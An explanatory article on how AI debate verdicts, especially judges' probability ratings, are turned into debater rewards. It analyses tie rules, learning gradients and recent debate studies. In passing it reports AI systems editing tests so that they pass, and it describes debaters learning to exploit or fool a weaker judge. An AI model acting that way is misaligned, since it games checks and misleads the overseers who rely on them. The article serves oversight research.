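# Reward design for AI debate when the judge assigns probabilities to the answers

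## How a debate is turned into rewards

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, often one weaker than the debaters. A fixed rule turns the judge's verdict into a numerical reward for each debater, and a learning algorithm adjusts the debaters to increase their rewards. The debaters learn whatever behavior the rule rewards, which may not be what its designer intended. If the judge only names a winner, the designer has few choices to make about the rule. Many more rules are possible when the judge states how probable each answer is, and some of the obvious ones have awkward consequences.

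A method like debate is needed because AI output can be hard to score. A program can check a numerical solution or run tests on code, but according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests to make them pass. Even experts find it hard to directly judge the full output of an AI agent working on its own.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system argue with the first. Their simplest version has five steps:

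1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as probable as possible.

The judge needs instructions for the fourth step, and the paper's sample instruction is to choose the agent that said "the most useful true thing". The judge therefore compares what the debaters contributed, so one can beat the other even if both gave the same answer. A judge who rated only the answers would have no basis for choosing between them.

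During training, one model plays both sides. This is called self-play, and it had already produced very strong programs for Go and chess. After training, a user can skip the arguing by asking the model a question and stopping at the second step.

### Judging a debate about an answer one cannot check

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. A person who sees only that answer cannot tell whether there is a better one. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. At each turn the judge is missing a fact, and the debater who stands to lose has a reason to supply it. The debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's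 mind.

The judge has seen only one line of argument about holidays. But two strong opponents chose that line, each trying to make it favor their own side, so its outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot evaluate a champion's opening move can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. For example, if the question is how many primes there are below a million, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about twenty splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial-time computation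 (computation whose length grows only moderately with the size of the question), debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, the same judge checking a single answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. They offer this as an analogy, since people are not polynomial-time algorithms and no trained model plays perfectly. With human judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and some false arguments may take longer to refute than the debate lasts.

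The 2018 paper reports one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits and a classifier as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels of an image. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying one each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The honest player won on 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit in advance. Both players found their moves by search, without any training, so the result applies to good play against a fixed judge and leaves open whether players would learn to play this well.

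Studies with human judges are more relevant. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about short stories that the judges could not read, except in brief quotations. The judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the right answer in half the cases. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. That is a real gain, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The starting accuracy was low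 partly by design, since about half the judges held a false general belief on the topic. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found something similar for AI judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but it gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden. So a reward rule has to work with judges who are often wrong and whose errors a debater can learn to exploit.

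### Games and learning

A reward is zero-sum when one debater gains exactly what the other loses, such as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. It is constant-sum when the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same number, such as r and 1 − r. Subtracting one half from each of these makes them zero-sum without changing the incentives. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Developers hope to reach one through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure. The model produces several outputs for the same question, and the algorithm compares each output's reward with the average, then makes the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely. These differences in reward are the training signal. If four arguments earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the algorithm makes the first more likely and the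 last less likely, and it leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. If all four earn 0.6, there is no training signal.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the game formally, which makes reward rules easier to analyse. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then alternate arguments. At the end, debater 1 receives a utility u1 between −1 and 1, and debater 2 receives u2 = −u1. All equilibria of a zero-sum game yield the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. The argument between perfect debaters therefore has a fixed value for each pair of answers, and the debate can be analysed as a single simultaneous choice of answers. This simplification assumes faultless arguing, which debaters do not achieve early in training, but it shows which answers a rule favours in the long run.

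Self-play may not reach the equilibrium, even if the equilibrium is a good one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. One debater then goes back to lying and beats the other. They knew of no theory that rules this out.

### No one is forced to lie

In the 2018 proposal, each debater chooses which answer to defend, unlike a lawyer or competitive debater, who is assigned a side. Both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues state the principle as "No one is forced to lie" and give two reasons for it. First, nobody knows in advance what would count as fooling the judge, so nobody can properly define the role of a debater meant to do it. Second, a design without that role does not explicitly train a model to deceive. They hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth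 as convincingly as they can.

Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because that requires a definition of honesty that nobody has. Two debaters with a shared reward could settle on statements that sound consistent but are false. Opposing rewards give each debater an incentive to expose the other. Much of the difficulty in designing rewards for debate comes from preserving that incentive even when the two agree about the answer.

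Later researchers have often dropped part of the principle, and debates now take three main forms. In the original form, the *free-answer debate*, each debater chooses the answer it defends.

In an *assigned-answer debate* the organisers fix two answers, normally one right and one wrong, and tell each debater which to defend. The debaters therefore always disagree, and one of them has to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues used this design, as did Carro and colleagues. The digit experiment of 2018 had the same structure. The reasoning was that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would come to choose it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried an intermediate version, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other.

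In a *proposer–critic debate*, one side offers the only answer and the other responds, usually by attacking it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model in both roles on mathematics problems. They sampled the judge's vote eight times per debate and gave the proposer a reward equal to the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The proposer can give any answer, but the critic gets a higher reward for persuading the judge to reject the solution, even when it is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose.

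### What the judge reports

If the judge only names a winner, a narrow defeat counts the same as a crushing one. A Go player who is behind will start a reckless fight for this reason, and Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to gamble too, perhaps on a subtle point that turns out to matter or on a misleading one. They suggest that the judge instead give Alice a graded score a between −1 and 1, and give Bob −a. Suppose a safe reply gives Alice −0.2 for certain, while a risky one gives her +0.2 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 otherwise. If only winning counts, the risky reply is better because the safe one never wins. Under the graded score, the risky reply averages −0.5, so Alice does better with the safe one.

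The judge's probabilities are a natural source for such scores, and a designer can ask for them in two ways. The first is to require probabilities that add up to one across the answers. The judges of Michael and colleagues gave reports of this kind, such as 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the judge picks a winner and states a confidence between 50% and 100%, which is equivalent, and each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side. The second way is to ask separately for the probability that the first debater's answer is correct (p1) and the probability that the second's is (p2). These don't have to add up to one, so both can be high or both low.

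An example with invented numbers shows the difference, and it will be used for all the reward rules. A question has a true answer T, a plausible falsehood F and a poor answer N. After the debate, the judge gives T a probability of 0.8, F 0.6 and N 0.1. The last column of the table shows what a judge might report if its probabilities had to sum to one, assuming it scales these three numbers to fit.

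| Answers of debaters 1 and 2 | Separate ratings p1, p2 | Ratings that sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| T and F | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| T and N | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.89, 0.11 |
| F and N | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| T and T | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| F and F | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| N and N | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50 |

When both debaters give the same answer, a judge who must divide one unit of probability between them can only assign 50/50, whether the answer is true or clearly wrong. If the judge rates each answer separately, the ratings show how likely the judge thinks the shared answer is to be correct. The debaters' rewards may still not reflect this, depending on the formula. For example, if the first debater receives p1 − p2 and the second receives p2 − p1, both rewards are zero in each of the last three rows, however high or low the ratings are.

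The judge's probabilities of 0.8 for T and 0.6 for F add up to 1.4, which is inconsistent if T and F cannot both be true. The example uses them anyway because a judge who considers each answer separately may find both convincing. If judges never found both convincing, a debater would have much less to gain from arguing for a plausible false answer.

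## Paying the difference between the judge's two probabilities

In 2020 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who research AI alignment theory, argued online about how a judge should decide a free-answer debate. Demski wanted instructions for the judge that would make debaters honest by the end of training and also teach them something along the way. Kosoy thought the judge should just report an honest opinion, and suggested two ways to turn that opinion into rewards.

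In her first version, the judge picks the answer it thinks more likely to be true. If the two are too close to call, for example because they are identical, the judge flips a coin. In her second version nobody picks a winner. The judge states p1 and p2 separately, and the rewards are:

- debater 1 receives p1 − p2
- debater 2 receives p2 − p1

Each reward lies between −1 and +1, and the two always sum to zero. Kosoy claimed that both debaters would then answer honestly in equilibrium.

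### Which answer pays best

In the earlier example, the judge rates the true answer T at 0.8, the plausible falsehood F at 0.6 and the poor answer N at 0.1. If these ratings do not depend on what the other debater says, debater 1's rewards under p1 − p2 are as follows.

| Debater 1's answer | Opponent answers T | Opponent answers F | Opponent answers N |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| F | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |
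| N | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |

In every column, T earns 0.2 more than F and 0.7 more than N, so debater 1 does best with T whatever its opponent says. The same holds for debater 2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to answer T, and both then receive 0.

If the judge's rating of each answer is fixed, debater 1's choice of answer changes p1 but not p2, so a reward of p1 − p2 gives it the same incentive in choosing an answer as a reward of p1 alone. The subtraction matters once the debaters' arguments can change the ratings. Suppose debater 1 defends T, rated 0.8, against F and points out a flaw that lowers F's rating from 0.6 to 0.2. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6 under p1 − p2, but would stay at 0.8 under p1 alone.

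When arguments can change the ratings, T may no longer be the best reply to every opponent. But both debaters answering T is still an equilibrium as long as no other answer is rated higher than T after a debate between the two.

Kosoy's coin-flip version is cruder. If a win gives +1 and a loss −1, both T and F get +1 against N, so a debater facing a poor opponent has no reason to prefer the truth to the plausible falsehood. If the opponent answers N nine times out of ten, T's average advantage over F is 0.1 under the coin-flip version and 0.2 under the difference. If the opponent never answers N, T's advantage is 1 under the coin-flip version and still 0.2 under the difference. When both debaters give the same answer, they each get exactly 0 under the difference, but the coin gives one +1 and the other −1 at random, which adds noise to the learning that averages out only over many debates.

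### When the judge prefers the falsehood

If two of the ratings are swapped, so that the judge gives F 0.8 and T 0.6, F earns 0.2 more than T against every opponent, and both debaters defend the falsehood in the only equilibrium. The reward depends only on the judge's ratings, so it follows the judge's ranking whether or not that ranking is right.

Debate is supposed to help here because only the ratings the judge gives after hearing both sides count. Suppose F looks better at first, but a debater defending T can bring F down to 0.3 by exposing its flaw. That debater earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so a model that had settled on F has an incentive to abandon it. If no debater can make the flaw clear to the judge, the model has no such incentive.

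Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, found in *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) that a judge's ratings were a good guide to correctness on one kind of task and a bad one on another. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem, then calculated the effect of keeping the one, out of as many as 20, that a weaker judge model rated most likely to be correct. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Accuracy no longer fell when the judge also read a critique of each solution. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selecting by the judge's rating without any critique raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The experiment only selected among finished solutions, with no training, and covered only 28 questions in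 three domains.

### Taking logarithms first

A designer could also base the reward on the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use such a formula to compare oversight methods, but not for training. Their formula is log pT − log pF, where pT is how strongly the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer and pF is how strongly it believes one that argues for the false answer. If pT is 0.8 and pF is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not sum to one, because in general they come from separate situations.

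A reward of log p1 − log p2 would also be zero-sum, and T would earn 0.29 more than F against any opponent. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the sizes of the rewards change a lot because this reward depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Lowering the opponent's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 0.09 to the reward under the plain difference and 2.30 under the logarithmic one. Raising one's own probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.1 under either. A debater trained on the logarithmic reward would therefore gain most from further lowering the judge's probability for an answer that was already losing. The reward would be infinite if the judge ever reported a probability of zero.

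Sudhir and colleagues give the risk of infinities as their reason for preferring Brier scores, which use squared errors, in practice. Their Brier formula is

−[(pT − 1)² + pF²] + [pT² + (pF − 1)²],

and if one multiplies out the brackets, everything cancels except 2(pT − pF). So the version they recommend is Kosoy's difference multiplied by two.

Their experiment therefore directly tests how well her formula would reward the truth. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and somewhat stronger models as debaters, Sudhir and colleagues found that debate produced a larger gap in favor of the true answer than any other method they tried. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, did worse than leaving the judge to decide alone. They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The questions were easy, and the debaters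 were prompted to argue for true or false answers, so the result is little evidence of what debaters would choose after training.

The same paper has a simple model of that choice. An AI picks the true answer with probability

e^(d/β) / (1 + e^(d/β)),

where d is the difference in score and β measures how randomly the AI behaves. With d = 0.29 and β = 0.1, it picks the truth about 95% of the time. Two such debaters would both answer T in about 90% of debates and would disagree in only about 10%. If the reward works as intended, then, debates between identical answers soon become the normal case.

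### The dispute over identical answers

Demski objected that p1 − p2 gives no training signal when both debaters give the same answer, so training can stall before the model has found a good answer. He expected identical answers at the end of training, when both debaters have converged, and also near the beginning, because the same neural network plays both sides and tends to answer a question the same way twice. Adding random noise to the network might not fix this for long, since the network can learn to ignore noise that doesn't help it. He preferred to encourage different answers, for instance by awarding ties to the first debater.

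Kosoy replied that identical answers earn a reward of only 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a learning algorithm should keep exploring other strategies that might earn more. But she conceded that when the answers are the same, neither debater has an incentive to find flaws in the other's answer, so they may learn less from the debate.

A small calculation with invented ratings shows how far each side is right, though no real training run is this simple. The model can give only two answers, T and F, rated 0.8 and 0.6. Whichever debater it plays, it answers T with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number that represents its preference for T. The algorithm changes θ in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which a debater's expected reward rises with θ while its opponent stays the same.

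The opponent's average rating is 0.6 + 0.2q. A debater that answers T therefore earns 0.2(1 − q) on average, and one that answers F earns −0.2q. The gap between the two is 0.2 for every value of q. To get the gradient, one multiplies this gap by the rate at which q responds to θ, which is q(1 − q):

gradient = 0.2q(1 − q).

The two debaters give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), because either of them can be the one that says T.

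| Probability q of answering T | Average advantage of T over F | Gradient | Debates with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2% |

Kosoy is right that a reward of 0 does not stop the model from changing. Even when the debater almost always answers F, it earns 0.198 on average when it tries T and −0.002 when it answers F, so the algorithm moves towards T. Demski is right that this can take a very long time. If θ changes continuously at a rate equal to the gradient, q takes about 66 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, about 540 from 0.01, and about 5,060 from 0.001. If the true answer is initially ten times rarer, learning it therefore takes roughly eight to ten times as long.

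Sampling makes this worse. If the algorithm compares eight answers from one debater and q = 0.01, there is about a 92% chance that all eight are F, in which case the comparison provides no information about T.

The rows for 0.01 and 0.99 have the same gradient, so a model that has nearly settled on the falsehood gets as weak a push as one that has nearly settled on the truth. A developer cannot tell the two models apart from their rewards either, because in self-play the average reward across the two debaters is zero throughout training. The judge's ratings do differ, at 0.6 when both debaters answer F and 0.8 when both answer T, but a developer who relied on them would be trusting the same judge whose errors are the concern.

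### How exploration can point the wrong way

Demski gave another reason to doubt that exploration would help the model. Most random departures from its usual answer are worse than that answer, and the right answer may be rare among them. Training may then teach the model to vary its answers less.

The invented ratings show how this can happen. Suppose the model answers F 98% of the time, N 1.9% and T 0.1%, with a separate preference number for each answer. Its average rating is then about 0.591. The gradient on each preference is the answer's probability times the amount by which its rating exceeds the average:

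- for F, 0.98 × (0.6 − 0.5907) ≈ 0.0091
- for N, 0.019 × (0.1 − 0.5907) ≈ −0.0093
- for T, 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.5907) ≈ 0.0002

The push towards F is more than forty times the push towards T, although T is the better answer. F gains mainly because N is so bad. Since the three probabilities must sum to one, T becomes slightly less likely at first. Its probability starts to recover only when N's is close to zero, and by then the model almost always answers F.

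Some training algorithms can reduce this problem by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which makes rare differences count for more. In the example with two answers, the gradient then falls only about fivefold between q = 0.5 and q = 0.01, instead of twenty-fivefold. The division doesn't help when all the samples in a group are identical, because there is no difference to enlarge. Another participant in the 2020 discussion thought simple tricks could solve the problem, such as a bonus for varied answers that the developer gradually removes. Such a bonus acts like β in the formula of Sudhir and colleagues. At a strength of 0.1 and with a gap of 0.2, it would hold q at about 0.88 and the debaters would disagree in 21% of debates, but the model would keep defending F about one time in eight until the bonus is gone.

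To deal with weak early feedback, Kosoy proposed giving the system other data first, for instance by training it on human debates. Developers now routinely do something similar, since debaters start out as language models already trained on large amounts of human text. These debaters rarely begin with answers as poor as N. But early feedback is just as weak for a model that starts out with a strong tendency to give one particular wrong answer.

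### Training without an opponent fades too

The gradient also shrinks without debate. If a single model with no opponent is rewarded with the judge's rating of its own answer, its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), and the gradient is again 0.2q(1 − q). Any method that learns by comparing a model's own outputs has smaller differences to learn from as the outputs become alike. One reply to Demski's objection is therefore that, as far as answers are concerned, training with p1 − p2 stalls no sooner than ordinary training with the same judge.

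*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports this kind of fading in real training, though with a different kind of debate, in which a model reads several attempts at a problem and then revises its own answer. The training procedure discards every response with zero advantage, meaning its reward equals its group's average. The share of such responses grew as training went on, and most of the learning from debates happened early.

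There the signal faded because the model was getting better at the training problems, and its accuracy could be checked against known solutions. Developers would use a judged debate on questions without known solutions, where they could not tell whether the signal had faded because the model had become right or consistently wrong.

Ties also depend on how finely the judge grades. Arcadia Alignment used the judge's probability as a continuous score because sampling a yes-or-no verdict five times would have left many different solutions tied at five out of five. Probabilities remove such ties, which helps Kosoy's formula, but they cannot separate two debaters who defend the same answer, because the judge then has only one answer to rate.

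### The arguments lose their signal

Debate also loses feedback on arguments. Besides learning which answer to give, as a model trained alone does, a debater has to learn to find flaws, explain them to a judge and defend itself against false objections. With a reward of p1 − p2, it can learn these skills only from debates in which the answers differ.

Suppose both debaters answer F, and debater 2 knows a fatal flaw in it. If debater 2 keeps quiet, the judge rates the answer 0.6 for both, and both rewards are 0. If it explains the flaw, the judge lowers the rating to 0.1 for both, and both rewards are still 0, so debater 2 gets no reward for telling the judge something important. Similarly, if both answer T and one of them makes a false objection that lowers the rating to 0.5, its reward doesn't fall, and the other debater gets no reward for refuting the lie.

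To benefit from the flaw, debater 2 has to switch from F to an answer that will end up with a higher rating, and it has to do so before the arguing starts, when both debaters commit to their answers. If it can defend T, it earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it sees that F is wrong but does not know the right answer, answering N earns a positive reward only if it can drive F's rating below 0.1.

So at q = 0.99, with fixed ratings, only about ten debates in a batch of 500 can teach the model anything about arguing. That could start the cycle Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Their sample instruction for the judge let one debater win even when both gave the same answer. Under Kosoy's formula, neither debater can win in that case, but the judge has to say how likely each answer is to be correct, which is an easier question to pose.

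Taking logarithms would not restore the signal, and neither would any other zero-sum formula that uses only the two ratings and treats the debaters alike. When the ratings are equal, such a formula must give both debaters the same reward, and in a zero-sum game that reward can only be 0. A designer who wants to reward arguments when the answers are identical must therefore favor one debater, give up the zero-sum property or let the judge score something besides the answers. Otherwise, the designer must make sure that the answers differ.

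### Two-answer debates in 2026

All of this was theoretical in 2020. Since then, several teams have either run language-model debates with two freely chosen answers or decided against doing so, and their reports mostly support Demski.

Lennie Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, did not want to assign positions. They found that two debaters who each offered a solution often arrived at essentially the same one. The debaters then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued about superficial or irrelevant details. Wells and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for switching to a proposer and a critic, but they published no count of how often it happened, so their account is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

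Carro and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by requiring each debater to hold to its assigned statement, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. If so, even a fixed pair of opposing answers does not guarantee a real disagreement.

In work published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako ran two-answer debates on programming tasks and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, without training the debaters. With GPT-5-mini, both debaters were right in 82% of the programming debates and 44% of the puzzle debates. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% and 6%. Two correct programs can differ in their text, but a judge that rates only correctness should rate them the same. Each puzzle has only one correct grid, so two correct answers are identical.

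The puzzle figure also shows that debaters can agree often even when their average accuracy is moderate. Elasky and Nakasako put the accuracy of GPT-5-mini on ARC-AGI at 44–48%. Two independent attempts with a 48% chance of success would both succeed only about 23% of the time, but both succeeded 44% of the time. The right answers evidently cluster on the same questions. A model that is right half the time overall may have q close to 1 on some questions and close to 0 on others, and the gradient is small in both cases. Debaters with an average accuracy near 50% may therefore disagree less than half the time, contrary to what the middle row of the table above might suggest.

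The judge in these experiments was particularly weak at catching shared errors, though it could declare both answers right or both wrong. When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, it reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after the two debaters had each argued for their own program without responding to the other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. A judge that also stated probabilities might well give two high ones here, and their difference would be close to zero, just as it is for two correct programs. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because some of the programs counted as wrong may have been right. The team later gave up the benchmark these tasks came from because too many of its correctness labels were unreliable.

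The same experiments suggest why the loss of feedback on arguments matters. A judge that saw only the two answers did as well as or better than a judge that read the debate in nearly every condition, so the speeches of untrained debaters helped the judge little or not at all. One hint that training might improve the speeches is that the judge's accuracy in the puzzle debates rose by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points with GPT-5-mini when the debater wrote four versions of each speech and used the best-scoring one. Elasky and Nakasako link the improvement to the difficulty of the puzzles, which left more room for genuine disagreement than the programming tasks. But the gain was statistically significant only in comparisons where a single proposer faced a critic, so it is weak evidence about debates with two answers.

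When Elasky and Nakasako continued the project with Naman Goyal, the three dropped the two-proposer design early on. They wrote that they had realized debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on the quality of its final answer. This criticism applies most strongly to a scheme in which each debater's reward is its own rating. Subtracting the opponent's rating does create a reason to attack, worth 0.4 in the example of T against F. But that reason disappears when the answers match in quality, which by their own earlier figures happened most of the time on the programming tasks.

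In the design that replaced it, Elasky and colleagues had the critic check the proposer's answer instead of producing a competing one. They found that models that solved 60–74% of the tasks on their own judged answers correctly 76–91% of the time. This suggests that a debater giving the same wrong answer as its opponent could sometimes have spotted the error if it had had a reason to check. How often is less clear, because these critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, and a checker that approves nearly everything also does well when most answers are right.

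## How the rule for ties shapes the answers offered

Demski's own remedy, in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), was to put one debater at a disadvantage if the two agreed. He had in mind a free-answer debate in which debater 2 sees debater 1's answer before choosing its own, and ties go to debater 1. He labelled the post as thinking out loud, and it offers arguments but no experiments.

In the holiday debate of Irving and colleagues, the debaters answer in the same order, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. If she does, Bob can repeat her answer or defend a worse one, and the tie rule determines which choice is better for him.

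### The price of copying

Suppose that debaters who give different answers receive p1 − p2 and p2 − p1, as in Kosoy's formula, and that debater 2 loses an amount d to debater 1 when it copies. Three tie rules then differ only in d:

- **A draw** gives both debaters 0, so d = 0.
- **A coin flip** gives one debater +1 and the other −1 at random, so d is 0 on average.
- **Demski's rule** gives the tie to debater 1, so d is positive. It is 1 if a tie counts as a complete defeat.

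If the judge rates debater 1's answer a and the best different answer b, debater 2 earns b − a by offering the rival answer and −d by copying. It does better with the rival when b − a > −d, which is the same as

a − b < d.

So debater 2 disagrees whenever the gap between the two ratings is smaller than the reward it loses by copying. If the ratings are the usual 0.8 for T, 0.6 for F and 0.1 for N, and arguments do not change them, debater 2's rewards are as follows.

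| Debater 1's answer | Debater 2 answers T | Debater 2 answers F | Debater 2 answers N |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | −d | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| F | +0.2 | −d | −0.5 |
| N | +0.7 | +0.5 | −d |

If debater 1 has answered T, debater 2 copies it as long as d is below 0.2. Above 0.2, it does better by defending the plausible falsehood, F. Above 0.7, even the poor answer N beats copying, but N is never the best choice because debater 2 loses less by answering F. If debater 1 has answered F, debater 2 gains 0.2 by answering T, whatever the tie rule. Debater 2 therefore challenges a wrong first answer even without Demski's rule, at least when the judge's ratings are sound. The rule's effect is to produce a disagreement when the first answer is right, which requires debater 2 to defend a wrong answer.

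Debater 1 can work all this out in advance. Answering T earns it d or 0.2, whichever is smaller, while F earns −0.2 and N earns −0.7, so it answers T under all three rules. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later essay by Demski. He argued that a developer can still use debater 1 even if debater 2 does whatever gives it a chance of success. That is a fair reply about the final answers, but in self-play one network plays both debaters, so on such questions half of its training would reward it for making a falsehood convincing.

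The coin flip gives the same incentives on average as the draw, but its noise can mislead training. If the model copies T eight times, the average of the eight coin flips falls below −0.2 about 36% of the time, and in those cases the falsehood looks like the better choice.

### When the judge only names a winner

Demski proposed his rule for a judge who picks a winner, and with such a judge the incentive to lie is stronger. Under his rule, a debater who copies the other's answer is certain to lose, so a false answer is the better choice if it has any chance of fooling the judge. If a coin flip settles ties instead, copying wins half the time, and a false answer is better only if it fools the judge more than half the time.

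In the 2018 digit experiment, the liar won on 12.6% of the images when the honest player moved first and the judge saw six pixels. A debater 2 in the liar's position would therefore win 12.6% of the time by lying. By copying, it would win 50% of the time if ties were settled by a coin flip, and never under Demski's rule. Most of the successful lies swapped similar-looking digits, such as a 5 presented as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The liar had an unusual advantage because Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for it if any of the nine wrong digits succeeded, and both players' searches had full access to the judge. A debater that had to guess which lie would work would win less often, but under Demski's rule it would still do no worse by lying than by copying.

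### What the disagreement is worth

Demski's rule looks most useful when the judge starts out preferring the falsehood. Suppose the judge rates F at 0.8 and T at 0.6, and debater 1 answers F. If ties are draws, debater 2 copies F, because 0 is better than −0.2, and the judge never hears the case for T. Under Demski's rule with d above 0.2, debater 2 defends T instead, and the model gets practice at explaining what is wrong with F. The rule would help until the model can bring F's rating below 0.6, after which defending T is better than copying F even if ties are draws.

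It could also speed up the choice of answers. When debater 1 has answered F and the ratings are sound, debater 2 earns 0.2 + d more by answering T than by copying. At d = 1 this advantage is 1.2, six times what it is under a draw. But d also favours every other answer over F. If debater 2 answers F 98% of the time, N 1.9% and T 0.1%, as in the earlier example, a d of 0.6 pushes it away from F, but more than twice as strongly towards N as towards T.

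A designer would normally set one value of d for all questions, although the gap between the truth and the best falsehood varies. With d = 0.3, debater 2 lies when some falsehood comes within 0.3 of the truth and copies otherwise. It therefore lies on the questions where the judge finds it hardest to tell the answers apart, which are also the questions where debate can help most and where a false answer is most likely to win.

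Debater 2 can avoid the penalty with a smaller loss by rewording T. If the judge doesn't recognise the new wording as the same answer and rates it 0.79, debater 2 loses 0.01 instead of d. To prevent this, somebody has to decide when two answers count as the same, which Demski listed as one of the hidden difficulties of having two debaters answer the same question.

The rule can also interfere with other safeguards. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical tool that could look inside a neural network and detect deliberate lying. A developer would want to penalise any lying the tool detects, but if the design relies on debater 2 to lie, the penalty may stop training from making progress. The developer would be penalising debater 2 both for lying and for declining to lie. In the example, with a penalty of L for lying, debater 2 defends F only if 0.2 + L is less than d.

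### A judge who expects the second answer to be false

Demski also worried that, past some point, his own rule would give a worse training signal as the debaters became more truthful. If debater 1 usually gives the right answer and debater 2 usually gives a plausible falsehood, a judge who knows this has good reason to believe debater 1 before hearing any arguments. Debater 2's objections are probably lies, so the judge discounts them. Even if debater 2 catches debater 1 in an error, the error may have no bearing on the answer. This weakens the training signal because those objections were what discouraged debater 1 from answering falsely.

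He illustrated this with an invented debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The first AI says, without support, that the sum is 92. The second says it is 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second, and expects an argument about one of the halves. The first AI refuses to argue. It points out that the judge trusts it more, since whoever answers first can pick the truth, and that any further claim would only give its opponent something to attack. There isn't time to add up the whole list, so the judge can rely only on trust, and the first AI wins without anyone learning whether the sum was 92.

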